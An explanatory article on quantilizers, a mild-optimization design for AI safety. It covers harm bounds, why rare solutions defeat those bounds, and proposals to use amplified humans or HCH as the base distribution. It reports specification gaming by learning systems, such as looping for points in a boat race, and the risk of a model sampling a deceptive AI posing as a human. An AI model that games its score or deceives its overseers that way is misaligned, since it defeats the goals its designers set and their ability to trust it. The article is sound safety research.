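# Amplified and idealized human base distributions for quantilizers

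## What a quantilizer guarantees and why rare solutions defeat it

A quantilizer is an artificial agent designed to limit how hard it pursues its goal. A maximizer, the textbook model of a goal-directed agent, chooses the action with the highest expected score. A quantilizer starts with the actions that a trusted source, usually a human, might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks one at random from the best few percent. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI.

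Quantilizers are appealing because, under one condition on the harms involved, their expected harm is provably at most a known multiple of the harm the trusted source would do, however badly the designers have written the goal. But the multiple grows as the selection becomes stricter, and for tasks that humans almost never solve, it becomes so large that the proof offers no protection. Proposals to model the source on "amplified" or idealized humans are meant to fix this, because such humans would solve these tasks more often.

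### An agent with an imperfect goal

People who write down a goal for a machine usually leave something out. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market. Its utility function (the numerical score it tries to raise) counts only profits, so a maximizer will choose the most profitable plan even if that plan crashes the market.

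This has already happened on a small scale. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a learning system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. It scored by circling endlessly through a single boost and never finished the race. In another case, designers evolved simulated creatures for walking speed, and the creatures grew long legs and fell over.

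In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call the general pattern extremal Goodhart. It is a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. A score that tracks the real aim among typical actions may stop tracking it among extreme ones, and an observer who has watched only weak optimization may see no sign of this beforehand.

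Asking for a result that is merely good enough does not solve the problem, as LessWrong's wiki entry *Mild optimization* explains with the example of an agent that has to paint one car pink. Suppose the agent may carry out any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. Building a second, much more powerful agent that will do anything to get the car painted also meets that threshold, which doesn't limit how strange a plan can be. Taylor's design adds that limit by tying the agent to what the trusted source would plausibly do.

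### The definition

A q-quantilizer uses a base distribution D, which gives each action the probability that the source would take it, and a utility function U, which scores each action by how well the agent expects it to serve the stated goal. It also takes a number q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by U and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a cutoff where their total probability under D reaches q. It then picks among these in proportion to D. The probability Q(a) that it takes action a is therefore D(a)/q for every action above the cutoff and 0 for every action below it. The action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability.

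Suppose a person would choose plan A with probability 10 percent, B with 30 percent and C with 60 percent, and U ranks A above B and B above C. A 0.1-quantilizer always picks A. A 0.2-quantilizer picks A and B equally often, and a 0.4-quantilizer picks A 25 percent of the time and B 75 percent.

At q = 1, nothing falls below the cutoff, so the agent imitates the person. As q shrinks toward 0, the agent approaches a maximizer over the actions to which D gives some probability. Carey points out that it can't choose any other action, however small q is.

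No one can write down D for a human being. As a substitute, Adam Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) describes training a generative model on text that people have written, prompting it with the task, drawing about 1/q answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This procedure, best-of-n sampling, approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/n. It respects a similar limit, since an answer can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under D. A rough quantilizer is easy to build with a language model and a scoring function, although LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. The hard part is getting a distribution that deserves trust.

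### The guarantee

One inequality does all the work. By construction, no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under D:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning the harm that U fails to count, and assume for the moment that h is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is that of the base distribution D. In MIRI's examples, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If h is 1 for any action that causes a catastrophe and 0 for any other, the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe. So if one sample from D causes a catastrophe with probability c, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most c/q.

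The designers can use this guarantee without knowing anything about h, so they don't have to list the dangerous actions or be able to recognize one. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. The pick is very likely fine, even though nobody has inspected any of the apples. MIRI's example is an agent with the goal of curing cancer. It could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A carelessly specified U might give that plan a high score. But a human researcher would almost never adopt it, and the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to adopt it as the researcher is.

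Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves higher expected U. Suppose a method keeps expected hidden cost within 1/q times the expected hidden cost under D, for every possible h. It can't give any action more than 1/q times its probability under D, because the bound would fail if that action carried all the hidden cost. Under this cap, expected U is highest when the best action gets as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

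The adversary is also the reason the agent picks at random. If the agent settled on one action, the adversary could concentrate the loss on that action. Carey notes that many algorithms that blend imitation with optimization do settle on one action, the one with the highest weighted sum of the two objectives. If the possible actions form a continuum, any single action has probability zero under D, so the possible loss has no limit.

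The optimality theorem holds for designers who know nothing about the hidden cost beyond its average under D. A designer who has more information, such as a reason to think that U is not pathologically wrong, may be able to do better than a quantilizer.

### When the discarded actions were doing good

Carey examined what happens without the important assumption that hidden costs are never negative, using a framework he calls the robust reward problem. An agent's true performance is U(a) + I(a), where U is the explicit reward and I is an implicit reward that the designer cares about but never wrote down. The agent does not know I, but it has demonstrations D, which are "k-adequate" if the average of I over D is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave things out of the instructions as long as the teacher's own conduct shows them. The agent then looks for the strategy with the best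 worst-case performance over every I that fits the demonstrations.

Taylor's original setting assumes that I is never above zero, so every departure from U is a loss. The quantilizer's guaranteed performance is then its expected U minus k/q, and no other method guarantees more. With k = 1, lowering q from 1 to 0.1 raises the penalty in this guarantee from 1 to 10, so the stricter selection improves the guarantee only if it raises expected U by more than 9. Quantilizing beats imitation when actions much better than average are fairly common.

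Suppose actions can also do hidden good. Half of what a person ordinarily does has an unrecorded benefit of 100 and the other half an unrecorded harm of 100. These average to zero, so the demonstrations look perfect. But if U ranks the harmful half on top, a 0.5-quantilizer keeps only that half and loses 100 every time. Multiplying the average harm by 1/q doesn't reveal this loss, because twice zero is still zero. Carey's extended theorem accounts for it by subtracting a further (1 − q)b/q, where b is the largest possible hidden benefit, which is exactly 100 in this case.

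The quantilizer loses its advantage when hidden benefits have no upper limit. If losses are limited but benefits are not, either plain optimization or plain imitation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. This is a realistic worry for an agent that acts freely in the world, where small everyday acts can have large consequences, good or bad, years later. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper already showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly where "ordinary" actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

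The chance of disaster is still at most c/q, whatever good the discarded actions were doing, because a probability cannot be negative. The bound does not cover the loss of benefits. An operator who notices a missing benefit can write it into U and start again, but a benefit that nobody knew about stays lost. That gap seems tolerable for someone who mainly fears disaster, and c/q is the quantity for them to watch.

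### Why rare solutions break the bound

Let s be the probability that one sample from D solves the task, and assume, generously, that U ranks every success above every failure. The top s of the distribution then contains only successes, so a quantilizer with q no larger than s always succeeds, and one with a larger q succeeds with probability s/q. The least risky quantilizer that always succeeds therefore has q about equal to s, which makes the bound on catastrophe c/s.

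Suppose a source is very safe, with c at one in a billion. If one attempt in a thousand solves the task, q is 0.001 and the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a million, which many people would accept for an important result. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the limit rises to one in a thousand. If one in ten billion succeeds, the formula gives 10, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

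A larger q does not fix the last case. At q = 10⁻⁶, the bound on the chance of disaster falls back to one in a thousand, but the chance of success falls to one in ten thousand, so the bound allows disaster to be ten times as likely as success.

Ordinary projects can have success rates this low. A project with ten steps, each of which a person gets right one time in ten, succeeds once in ten billion attempts. Quantilizing step by step does not help, because the factors multiply. Ten successive choices at q = 0.1 can raise the probability of a bad sequence by a factor of up to 10¹⁰, the same as a single choice at q = 10⁻¹⁰.

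*Embedded Agency* has the operator choose an acceptable risk r first and then set the fraction to c/r. If c is one in a billion and r is one in a million, the fraction is one in a thousand, and the agent can't reliably solve problems whose solutions are rarer than that. The operator will be somewhat tempted to raise r, which Demski and Garrabrant describe as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until a failure that may come suddenly.

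Jermyn makes the same point about a single draw from a model of a good person. Such a draw is very unlikely to take over the world and also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are improbable under the base distribution. The wiki entry on mild optimization extends this concern to the long run, arguing that if good outcomes are currently very improbable, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of them. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Finding a one-in-ten-billion answer takes about ten billion draws, which is equivalent to halving the field of candidates about 33 times. Jermyn concluded that quantilizing adds little to the underlying generative model. A commenter replied that the fair comparison is with systems that have no generative model, and expected the statistical tradeoff to matter less in practice than a training distribution that was unsafe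 to begin with.

A similar problem arises with language models. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) compares two measures of best-of-n sampling, where a learned reward model scores the answers. The first is the win rate, the chance that the selected answer scores at least as well as a fresh draw from the base model, which equals n/(n + 1). The second is regret, the shortfall in true quality caused by errors in the reward model, and its known lower bound grows with the square root of n. Going from 99 draws to 999 raises the win rate from 99 to 99.9 percent but roughly triples the lower bound on regret, an increase that the score alone does not reveal. As with the quantilizer, the bound grows as selection gets stronger. It grows more slowly than the quantilizer's factor of 1/q because the analysis limits the average squared error, which is a stronger assumption than a limit on average harm.

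Disaster may be unlikely even when the bound is vacuous, because c/q describes the worst case, in which every catastrophic action in D ranks above the cutoff. If catastrophes were unrelated to the ranking, their share among the selected actions would still be c, one in a billion, however small q became. If most of them were plain blunders that also fail at the task, selection would remove them and the agent would be safer than the person. The bound is the same in all these cases, and extremal Goodhart is a reason to take the worst one seriously, because plans that exploit a gap in U are the ones that get higher scores than they deserve.

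Demski and Garrabrant also ask how anyone would estimate c. Observation is impractical when failures are very rare, because to conclude with 95% confidence that a source fails less than once in a billion tries, one would have to watch about three billion tries without a failure. In practice, one has to estimate c by reasoning about what the source is like.

### Where a human distribution gets its spread

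So far D has been a range of possible actions that includes a few rare, very good ones, but a human source may not provide such a range. Suppose an imitation model, a machine-learned model that predicts what a person would do or write, becomes extremely good. For a particular person answering a particular question at a particular time, it might put 99.99 percent of its probability on one answer. A 0.1-quantilizer would then return that answer at least 99.9 percent of the time, whatever the utility function, because the alternatives have so little probability. Only with q near one in ten thousand or below could the other answers make up most of the selection, and then it matters a lot what those answers are.

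Part of the spread in D could reflect real chance in what the person thinks of. People usually miss good plans because they never think of them, and much less often because they consider and reject them. A designer can bring out this variation by querying the model on many slightly different situations, such as ones where the options come in another order, the room is a degree warmer, or a stray word has just crossed the person's mind. The answers make up D. Changing the room temperature is a poor way to vary a decision about whether to wear a jacket, but the method seems workable for most questions. This kind of spread also keeps the guarantee meaningful, because the person really would have taken every action in D under nearly the same circumstances.

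The rest of the sliver may come from the model's ignorance. A model can give an action a probability of one in a hundred million because it has seen too little to rule the action out. The person's good character is then no evidence about c, because the person would never take that action. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a similar arrangement, in which an agent pursues reward while staying close to a Bayesian model of trusted humans. Closeness here means a low KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The paper finds that the safe amount of divergence grows extremely slowly with more training data, even though the model comes to match the humans better, because unprecedented events remain possible and the data do not determine what the humans would do in them.

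A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is at most log(1/q), so the warning applies to it too, especially at small q, where the agent samples from the far tail of the model. In Jermyn's example of what that tail may contain, the model, after enough draws, simulates a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant human biologist. A rare solution and a rare model error look alike from the outside, since both are high-scoring answers that the model gives almost no probability.

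The proposed fix is to replace ordinary people as the source with people who have more time, more copies of themselves, better assistants or better judgment. Good solutions would then be common and s would be large, so the quantilizer could solve the task without a small q.

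## What a new base distribution must do to improve the guarantee

Modeling the source on better-equipped people changes the chance of catastrophe as well as the chance of success. Call the new source the amplified distribution, A. One sample from A solves the task with probability s_A and causes a catastrophe with probability c_A. The bound for a quantilizer that always succeeds, which was c/s for ordinary humans (D), is c_A/s_A for the new source. Amplification therefore improves the guarantee only if

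c_A/s_A < c/s.

In other words, it has to multiply the chance of success by more than it multiplies the chance of catastrophe.

In the earlier case, ordinary humans solve a task once in a million samples and cause a catastrophe once in a billion. The table shows three amplified distributions that each solve the task once in a hundred samples.

| Source | Success probability | Catastrophe probability | Bound on catastrophe |
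|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary humans (D) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ |
| A, success grows faster | 10⁻² (×10,000) | 10⁻⁸ (×10) | 10⁻⁶ |
| A, both grow equally | 10⁻² (×10,000) | 10⁻⁵ (×10,000) | 10⁻³ |
| A, catastrophe grows faster | 10⁻² (×10,000) | 10⁻³ (×1,000,000) | 10⁻¹ |

Each of the three sources finds a solution in about a hundred draws instead of a million, so they would look equally good in a test that measured only how often they solve problems. But compared with the guarantee for ordinary humans, the first source's guarantee is a thousand times better, the second's is the same, and the third's is a hundred times worse. The difference comes entirely from c_A, which is much harder to measure than s_A.

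Amplified humans can pass the test even if they are more dangerous than ordinary ones. In the earlier case where D succeeds once in ten billion samples and its bound is useless, an amplified source that succeeds one time in ten could cause catastrophes a hundred times as often as D and still have a bound of one in a million. But since s_A can't exceed 1, the bound is never lower than c_A. In the table, a source that causes a catastrophe more than once in a thousand samples can't improve on ordinary humans, even if it solves the task every time.

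A better guarantee may not mean better results. Carey trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simple tasks. The guarantee held in only one of them, a pinball video game, and there the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The clearest gain over imitation came from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that controlled a simulated hopping robot, a task with no guarantee. But nobody can test how a system handles catastrophes, so the guarantee matters more there than in pinball.

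### Why stricter selection does not help

A base distribution made by quantilizing D succeeds more often than D but doesn't improve the guarantee, because two rounds of quantilizing with the same ranking are equivalent to one stricter round.

Suppose the first round uses q₁. Every action that survives it has probability D(a)/q₁. The second round keeps the highest-scoring survivors, up to a total probability of q₂. Under D, those actions had a total probability of q₁q₂. The second round also divides each probability by q₂, so the result is

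D(a)/(q₁q₂),

which is what a single quantilizer with q = q₁q₂ would give. Taking the top tenth and then the top hundredth of that is the same as taking the top thousandth. Gillen's *Soft Optimization Makes the Value Target Bigger* (2023) measures the strength of a quantilizer's optimization by −log q, which in base 2 is the number of times the agent has halved the field. On this scale, the strengths of the two rounds simply add up. The derivation assumes that both rounds use the same ranking, so it does not cover a process that revises its goal between rounds.

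In the table, this is the case where both rates grow by the same factor. As long as q₁ is at least s, the first round raises the success probability from s to s/q₁. In the worst case, the round also keeps every catastrophic action, so the catastrophe probability rises from c to c/q₁ and the ratio of catastrophe to success is still c/s.

Other methods of selection have the same limit. The likelihood ratio of an action is how many times more probable it is under A than under D. If no action has a ratio above K, then c_A is at most Kc, and s_A is at most Ks. Suppose this is all anyone knows about c_A. The best available bound is then Kc/s_A, and because s_A is at most Ks,

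Kc/s_A ≥ Kc/(Ks) = c/s.

If the case for A's safety rests only on its resemblance to D, A's guarantee can't be better than D's. A better proof from the same information couldn't improve the guarantee much, because all the hidden cost could lie in the action with the largest likelihood ratio.

Suppose D represents a randomly chosen member of some profession, and the designers replace it with a model of the one in a thousand members with the best records. No action becomes more than 1,000 times more likely, because these members already made up a thousandth of D. But if the designers know only the profession's average rate of catastrophe, they can't rule out that all the dangerous members are in the group they picked. Selection alone therefore doesn't improve the guarantee. People usually know more than that about the experts they hire, and may have seen how an expert handles a conflict of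 interest. That kind of knowledge can improve the guarantee.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) shows a similar limit for controllers that sample a set of plans and then give more weight to those that score well on a reward learned from human preferences. The improvement they can guarantee is the gain in average score minus a penalty, which is the spread of the learned reward's errors across the plans multiplied by a measure of how uneven the weights are. If the errors vary at least as much as the scores do, the penalty is at least as large as the gain for every weighting, so no weighting has a better guarantee than equal weights. An error that affects all the plans equally does no harm, since it doesn't change the weights.

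### A plan with forty steps

Amplified humans would select among finished answers, but they could also check their work along the way and redo the parts that failed. This can have a much larger effect on success than on harm.

Suppose a plan has 40 steps. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability 1/2, whatever happened before, and does catastrophic harm with probability h = 10⁻¹². An ordinary person makes one attempt at each step, and the plan fails if any attempt fails. The chance of success is

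s = 2⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³.

There are at most 40 attempts, so the chance of harm is at most 40h, or 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The bound for a quantilizer that always succeeds is

c/s ≈ (4 × 10⁻¹¹)/(9 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 44,

which is vacuous.

Now suppose an amplified person can tell whether a step has worked and may try it up to ten times. A step fails only if all ten attempts fail, which happens with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that all 40 steps succeed is

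s_A = (1 − 2⁻¹⁰)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96.

There are up to 400 attempts, so c_A is at most 400h, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 0.96 leaves the bound at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Success is about a trillion times more likely than before, while the bound on harm has risen only tenfold. By this calculation, the amplified source passes the test by a factor of about a hundred billion.

But the amplified person's successful plans have exactly the same distribution as those of an ordinary person who gets every step right on the first try. At each of the 40 steps, the amplified person keeps the first attempt that works. The failed attempts before it don't influence it, so it has the same distribution as an ordinary person's successful single attempt.

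A quantilizer that uses D with q = s also returns plans from this distribution, because it keeps only the successes. So for the same finished plans, one calculation gives a useless bound of 44 and the other a bound of less than one in a billion. The two calculations rest on different assumptions about how harm arises.

### Harm in a step and harm in a whole plan

The bound of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ assumes that harm comes from single attempts, so it doesn't cover a plan that is harmful as a whole when none of its steps is. For example, forty changes to a power grid's software might each work as intended, pass review and do no damage, but together leave the grid open to a nationwide blackout.

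Suppose we know only that ordinary humans produce a harmful plan with probability at most 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Their successful plans have a total probability of 9 × 10⁻¹³, so every successful plan could be harmful without exceeding that limit. In that case, the amplified person would do harm 96 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. Amplification makes each successful plan about a trillion times more likely, so the limit on c_A that follows from D is about 42, and dividing by 0.96 again gives a bound of 44.

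The comparison would be the same with a safer source. If ordinary humans produced a harmful plan with probability 10⁻¹⁵, the bound for D would be about 1.1 in a thousand. Up to 1.1 in a thousand of the successful plans could then be harmful, and the same is true of the amplified person's plans. Checking the steps makes success almost certain but does not improve the guarantee.

If harm instead comes from single attempts, the original quantilizer was already safe. Half of all attempts succeed, so the chance that a successful attempt does harm is at most h divided by 1/2, or 2h. Over 40 steps, this adds up to at most 80h, or 8 × 10⁻¹¹. The bound of 44 was so much worse because it used only the total probability of harm, not where the harm came from. The amplified person needs slightly fewer than two attempts per step on average, so the expected number of attempts is below 80 and the chance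 of harm is also at most 80h. The two are equally safe, but checking takes much less work. The amplified person makes about 80 attempts, while a quantilizer that samples whole plans from D has to draw about a trillion plans.

When an agent quantilizes each step separately, the factors of 1/q multiply only if harm depends on the combination of steps. If total harm is the sum of the harms from individual steps, expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q, however many steps there are. With 40 steps and q = 1/2, the maximum factor is 2 instead of about a trillion.

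An agent can avoid the larger factor by quantilizing over whole plans, but then it has very little room to improve each step. If it uses q = 0.1 for a plan with 40 independent steps, it selects about as strongly as if it kept the best 94 percent of attempts at each step. This makes long tasks hard for quantilizers, and MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do poorly.

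Gillen suggests building a plan one action at a time while still sampling from the distribution that a quantilizer over whole plans would use. This works like quantilizing each action separately when two actions affect the cost independently, and like quantilizing over pairs when they interact. A commenter on the post doubted that this would help much, because the space of possible plans rarely splits cleanly into independent parts.

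Some tasks do split cleanly. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. They called the model separately for each move and drew answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. They also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model had become confused. The system made no errors. If each answer is wrong one time in a thousand, their formulas give a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ of solving the puzzle without voting, and about 99.9 percent with it. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

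Here, checking made an extremely rare success common, even though the check was much weaker than the one in the 40-step example. This depended on the errors being mostly unrelated, since voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. Two separate runs on the same 10,000 sampled moves had no errors in common.

Towers of Hanoi is an unusually favorable case, though, because moves that each follow the correct strategy always combine into a correct solution. Meyerson and colleagues also took the division into steps as given and put the strategy in every prompt. If that strategy had been harmful, voting would only have made the system carry it out more reliably.

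The disasters that quantilizers are meant to prevent often don't fit the assumption that harm comes from single attempts, though ordinary accidents such as a spilled chemical or a deleted file do. In MIRI's cancer example, the plan to spread another fatal illness might consist entirely of competent laboratory work. A person who checks only whether each experiment worked would approve all of them. Someone who also asks what the experiments are for might stop the project, but the guarantee would then depend on how good that person's judgment is.

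### Evidence about the amplified source

Designers who can't show that harm arises step by step could still pass the test by estimating c_A directly, without relying on what they know about D. Amplification makes this easier in one way. An ordinary person in the 40-step example produces about one successful plan in a trillion tries, so reviewers would never see one. The amplified person produces one almost every time, so reviewers could examine a thousand. If all were harmless, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 3 in 1,000 successful plans are harmful. Ordinary people's successful plans have the same distribution, so this would also be evidence about the original quantilizer.

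However, observation is still impractical for very rare failures. To support a figure of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, the reviewers would have to examine more than seven billion plans. They would also have to recognize harmful plans, which the original guarantee did not require anyone to do.

If A is an imitation model, researchers can look for rare failures more efficiently than by sampling at random. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe this research as still at an early stage, and estimate that measuring a probability of about one in 100,000 by ordinary sampling takes about a million samples. Their method pauses the model partway through its answers and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then generates more continuations from the likelier ones and fewer from the rest, and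 adjusts the weight of each so that the final estimate is unbiased. The method still needs a score that identifies the event, usually from another trained model.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion, but in very small models with one, two or four layers. The event is also much simpler than a catastrophe. It occurs when a particular token (a word or piece of a word) is the model's top choice. The paper's method breaks this rare event into a series of more common ones, much as nine successive one-in-ten events have a combined probability of one in a billion. The method usually did better than the strongest alternative when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more, as they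 should for a safety bound. The value of h in the 40-step example is a thousand times smaller than the smallest probability the paper studied.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes using a model's internal structure to estimate the probability of catastrophes too rare for any search to find. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at the same time, and each is active one time in a hundred. Multiplying the probabilities gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ without anyone having to find an example. Even a rough estimate could be useful, because a system that sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe would do so far more often than one that could cause it only by accident. So far, the center's methods have not outperformed importance sampling, which steers samples toward the rare event and corrects for the steering. The center also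 doesn't yet know how to build the catastrophe detector that the approach requires.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the features are independent. If they always activated together, the joint probability would be one in a hundred. An estimate of c_A made this way can therefore fail for the same reason as the step-by-step calculation, which also divides the danger into separate parts.

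## Whether more time, copies or assistants would make hard solutions common

Suppose for now that designers can get perfect copies of real people, so the base distribution has no modeling errors, and leave aside how likely those people are to cause a catastrophe. Amplification is still pointless unless the success probability with it, s_A, is much larger than the probability without it, s. Extra resources don't always raise the probability that much on a task that people almost never solve.

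The effect of more time, copies or assistants depends a lot on whether they provide more attempts or better ones. If each independent try has a one in ten billion chance of success, a century of daily tries raises the chance only to about 4 in a million. But people who spend years on a problem learn things, build tools and redo the steps that failed, as in the 40-step plan, rather than starting over each day.

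### Five ways to amplify a person

The simplest change is to give one person more time, and ask what they would do with a year or a thousand years instead of a day if they didn't age, get bored or forget. Most of the gain comes from learning. Someone who has never studied calculus has almost no chance of solving a hard calculus problem in a day, but may have a good chance after two years. The thousand-year case is harder to interpret because nobody has lived that long, so nobody knows what the person would be like by the end.

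Designers could instead imagine many copies of the person working together. The copies can divide up the work, try different approaches and check each other's results. Having more copies also gives more chances for one of them to have the right idea, but they all start with the same education and the same blind spots. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the person holds a mistaken belief that rules out the solution. If the person holds it, so does every copy, and unless something in the work exposes the mistake, s_A can't exceed 50 percent, however many copies there are.

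AI assistants can supply knowledge and skills that no number of copies of the person would have. In this case, the counterfactual is what the person would do with software that searches the literature, writes programs and tests conjectures. OpenAI describes a training method in which a person breaks a task into smaller ones that trained systems can already solve, then combines the results. Someone has to build the assistants first, and the gain depends on how good they are.

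Choosing more capable people is the least exotic change, because these people exist and have track records, and the counterfactual is only that someone else gets the job. But picking the best one in a thousand, as in the earlier example, can raise s by a factor of 1,000 at most, so a chance of one in ten billion becomes one in ten million at best. Selection doesn't help at all if nobody alive could solve the problem in the time allowed.

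Idealization replaces what the person would do with what the person would conclude after ideal reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and making no mistakes in reasoning. This describes how good the result should be, but not how to reach it. If "ideal" means that the person would find any solution that exists, s_A is high by definition, but the designers still don't know whether a real process would find one. Knowing "all the relevant facts" may also require work that reflection can't replace, such as running a clinical trial to learn whether a drug is safe for patients.

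### Humans consulting HCH

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an attempt to define ideal reflection. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Paul Christiano wrote that it was the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though it had plenty of problems.

Christiano imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. For any question, the machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had the machine. In other words,

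HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can put questions to HCH.

Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. In a version with a limited number of levels, HCH₀ is Hugh working alone, and HCHₙ is Hugh with access to HCHₙ₋₁.

The process works only if the questions get easier as they are passed down. If every Hugh passes on his question unchanged, the chain never ends and nobody does any work. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove it, but he sees that it would follow from three simpler statements, so he asks about each one separately. The copies who receive these may split them again, until someone gets a piece that he can prove in the time he has. The proofs then go back up the tree. Since copies on different branches don't communicate, they may prove the same statement thousands of times.

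This tree of separate questions is weak HCH. In strong HCH, the copies can also communicate with each other and share memory. Hugh can ask the same copy a follow-up question, or refer one copy to another. Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to divide difficult thinking among many people, explains why this matters in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. If every message has to contain all of its data, the copies can't even sort a list of a million items, because the first copy could never read the list. They can if messages may contain pointers, which are labels that stand for data or for other copies, because a copy can pass on a pointer without looking at what it stands for.

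Follow-up questions are a practical problem with real workers, because nobody can restore a person's state of mind from an hour ago. Ought lets a different worker continue from the written record and accepts losing whatever the first worker had in mind but didn't write down. Perfect copies would avoid this loss.

In principle, these arrangements can compute almost anything. According to Ought's taxonomy, workers with pointers could run a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computer program, with each worker performing one step. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that even amplification with weak HCH can reach every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the size of the input. The previous result reached only PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

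So the shape of the tree doesn't limit it. A worker can take part in any computation without understanding it, by looking up a rule and changing one symbol, but someone still has to come up with the right rules. The proofs show that a good way of using the tree exists, but the success probability depends on whether Hugh and his copies would find it.

### One long life or many short ones

The argument that HCH matches a person who thinks for a very long time starts from the fact that people who work on a problem for a year keep notes and continue from them each morning. If Hugh's notes at the end of each day contained everything important, he could hand them to a copy, who would work for a day and then hand updated notes to another copy. After 365 copies, the result would be the same as if one Hugh had worked for a year. HCH can include such a chain of copies, since Hugh can ask it to continue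 from his notes, and it can also explore many lines of work at once.

The obvious objection is that written notes can't replace memory. A reader asked Christiano what a ten-level tree could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion people, who together do three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could use pointers, and added that most others were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Adding people to the tree would not give anyone in it more than a day's experience of the subject.

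A simple model shows how this could stop progress. Suppose a worker can read the notes on ten days of earlier work in one day, and must read all of them before adding anything. Let K be the amount of work accumulated so far, in days. The next worker spends K/10 of the day reading and the rest adding new work, so K grows by 1 − K/10. The relay accumulates about nine days of work after 22 workers, but no more than ten after a million, because by then each worker spends almost the whole day reading. If every worker had a week instead of a day, the limit would be ten weeks.

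The relay can get past this limit if some workers spend their turns shortening the notes, or if the project splits into parts so that nobody has to read everything. Christiano defended the second possibility in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). Under a theory in which reality is the only thing that satisfies two conditions, A and B, one person could be responsible for A and another for B, and no one would have to hold the whole theory in mind.

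Other commenters thought success depended on the length of each life. One found it plausible that 100,000 scientists with a week each could replace one scientist with a year, but not that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one with a week. With such short turns, they would become "human transistors", carrying out a computation that none of them understood. Another doubted that even a week would be enough, because a scientist might need all of it to absorb what had happened so far.

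Christiano conceded that some abilities can't be divided up. A scientist may have a skill that works only when they consider an entire hypothesis at once. Short-lived copies can't use that skill by exchanging messages, so they would have to relearn it from scratch.

### From arithmetic to Hessian-free optimization

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a test case for this dispute. Copies of a smart person live for one day each. They start the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of it. Yudkowsky asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization.

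This is a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts the network's weights, which can number in the millions, to reduce its errors. The gradient shows how steeply the error rises or falls as each weight changes. It is also useful to know how the gradient itself changes, because this indicates how large a step to take. But for a million weights, that information fills a table of a trillion numbers, called the Hessian. Hessian-free optimization avoids writing out the table by asking about one direction at a time:

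change in gradient along v ≈ [g(w + εv) − g(w)]/ε.

Here w is the current set of weights, g is the gradient, v is the chosen direction and ε is a small number. The calculation needs two gradients instead of a trillion table entries.

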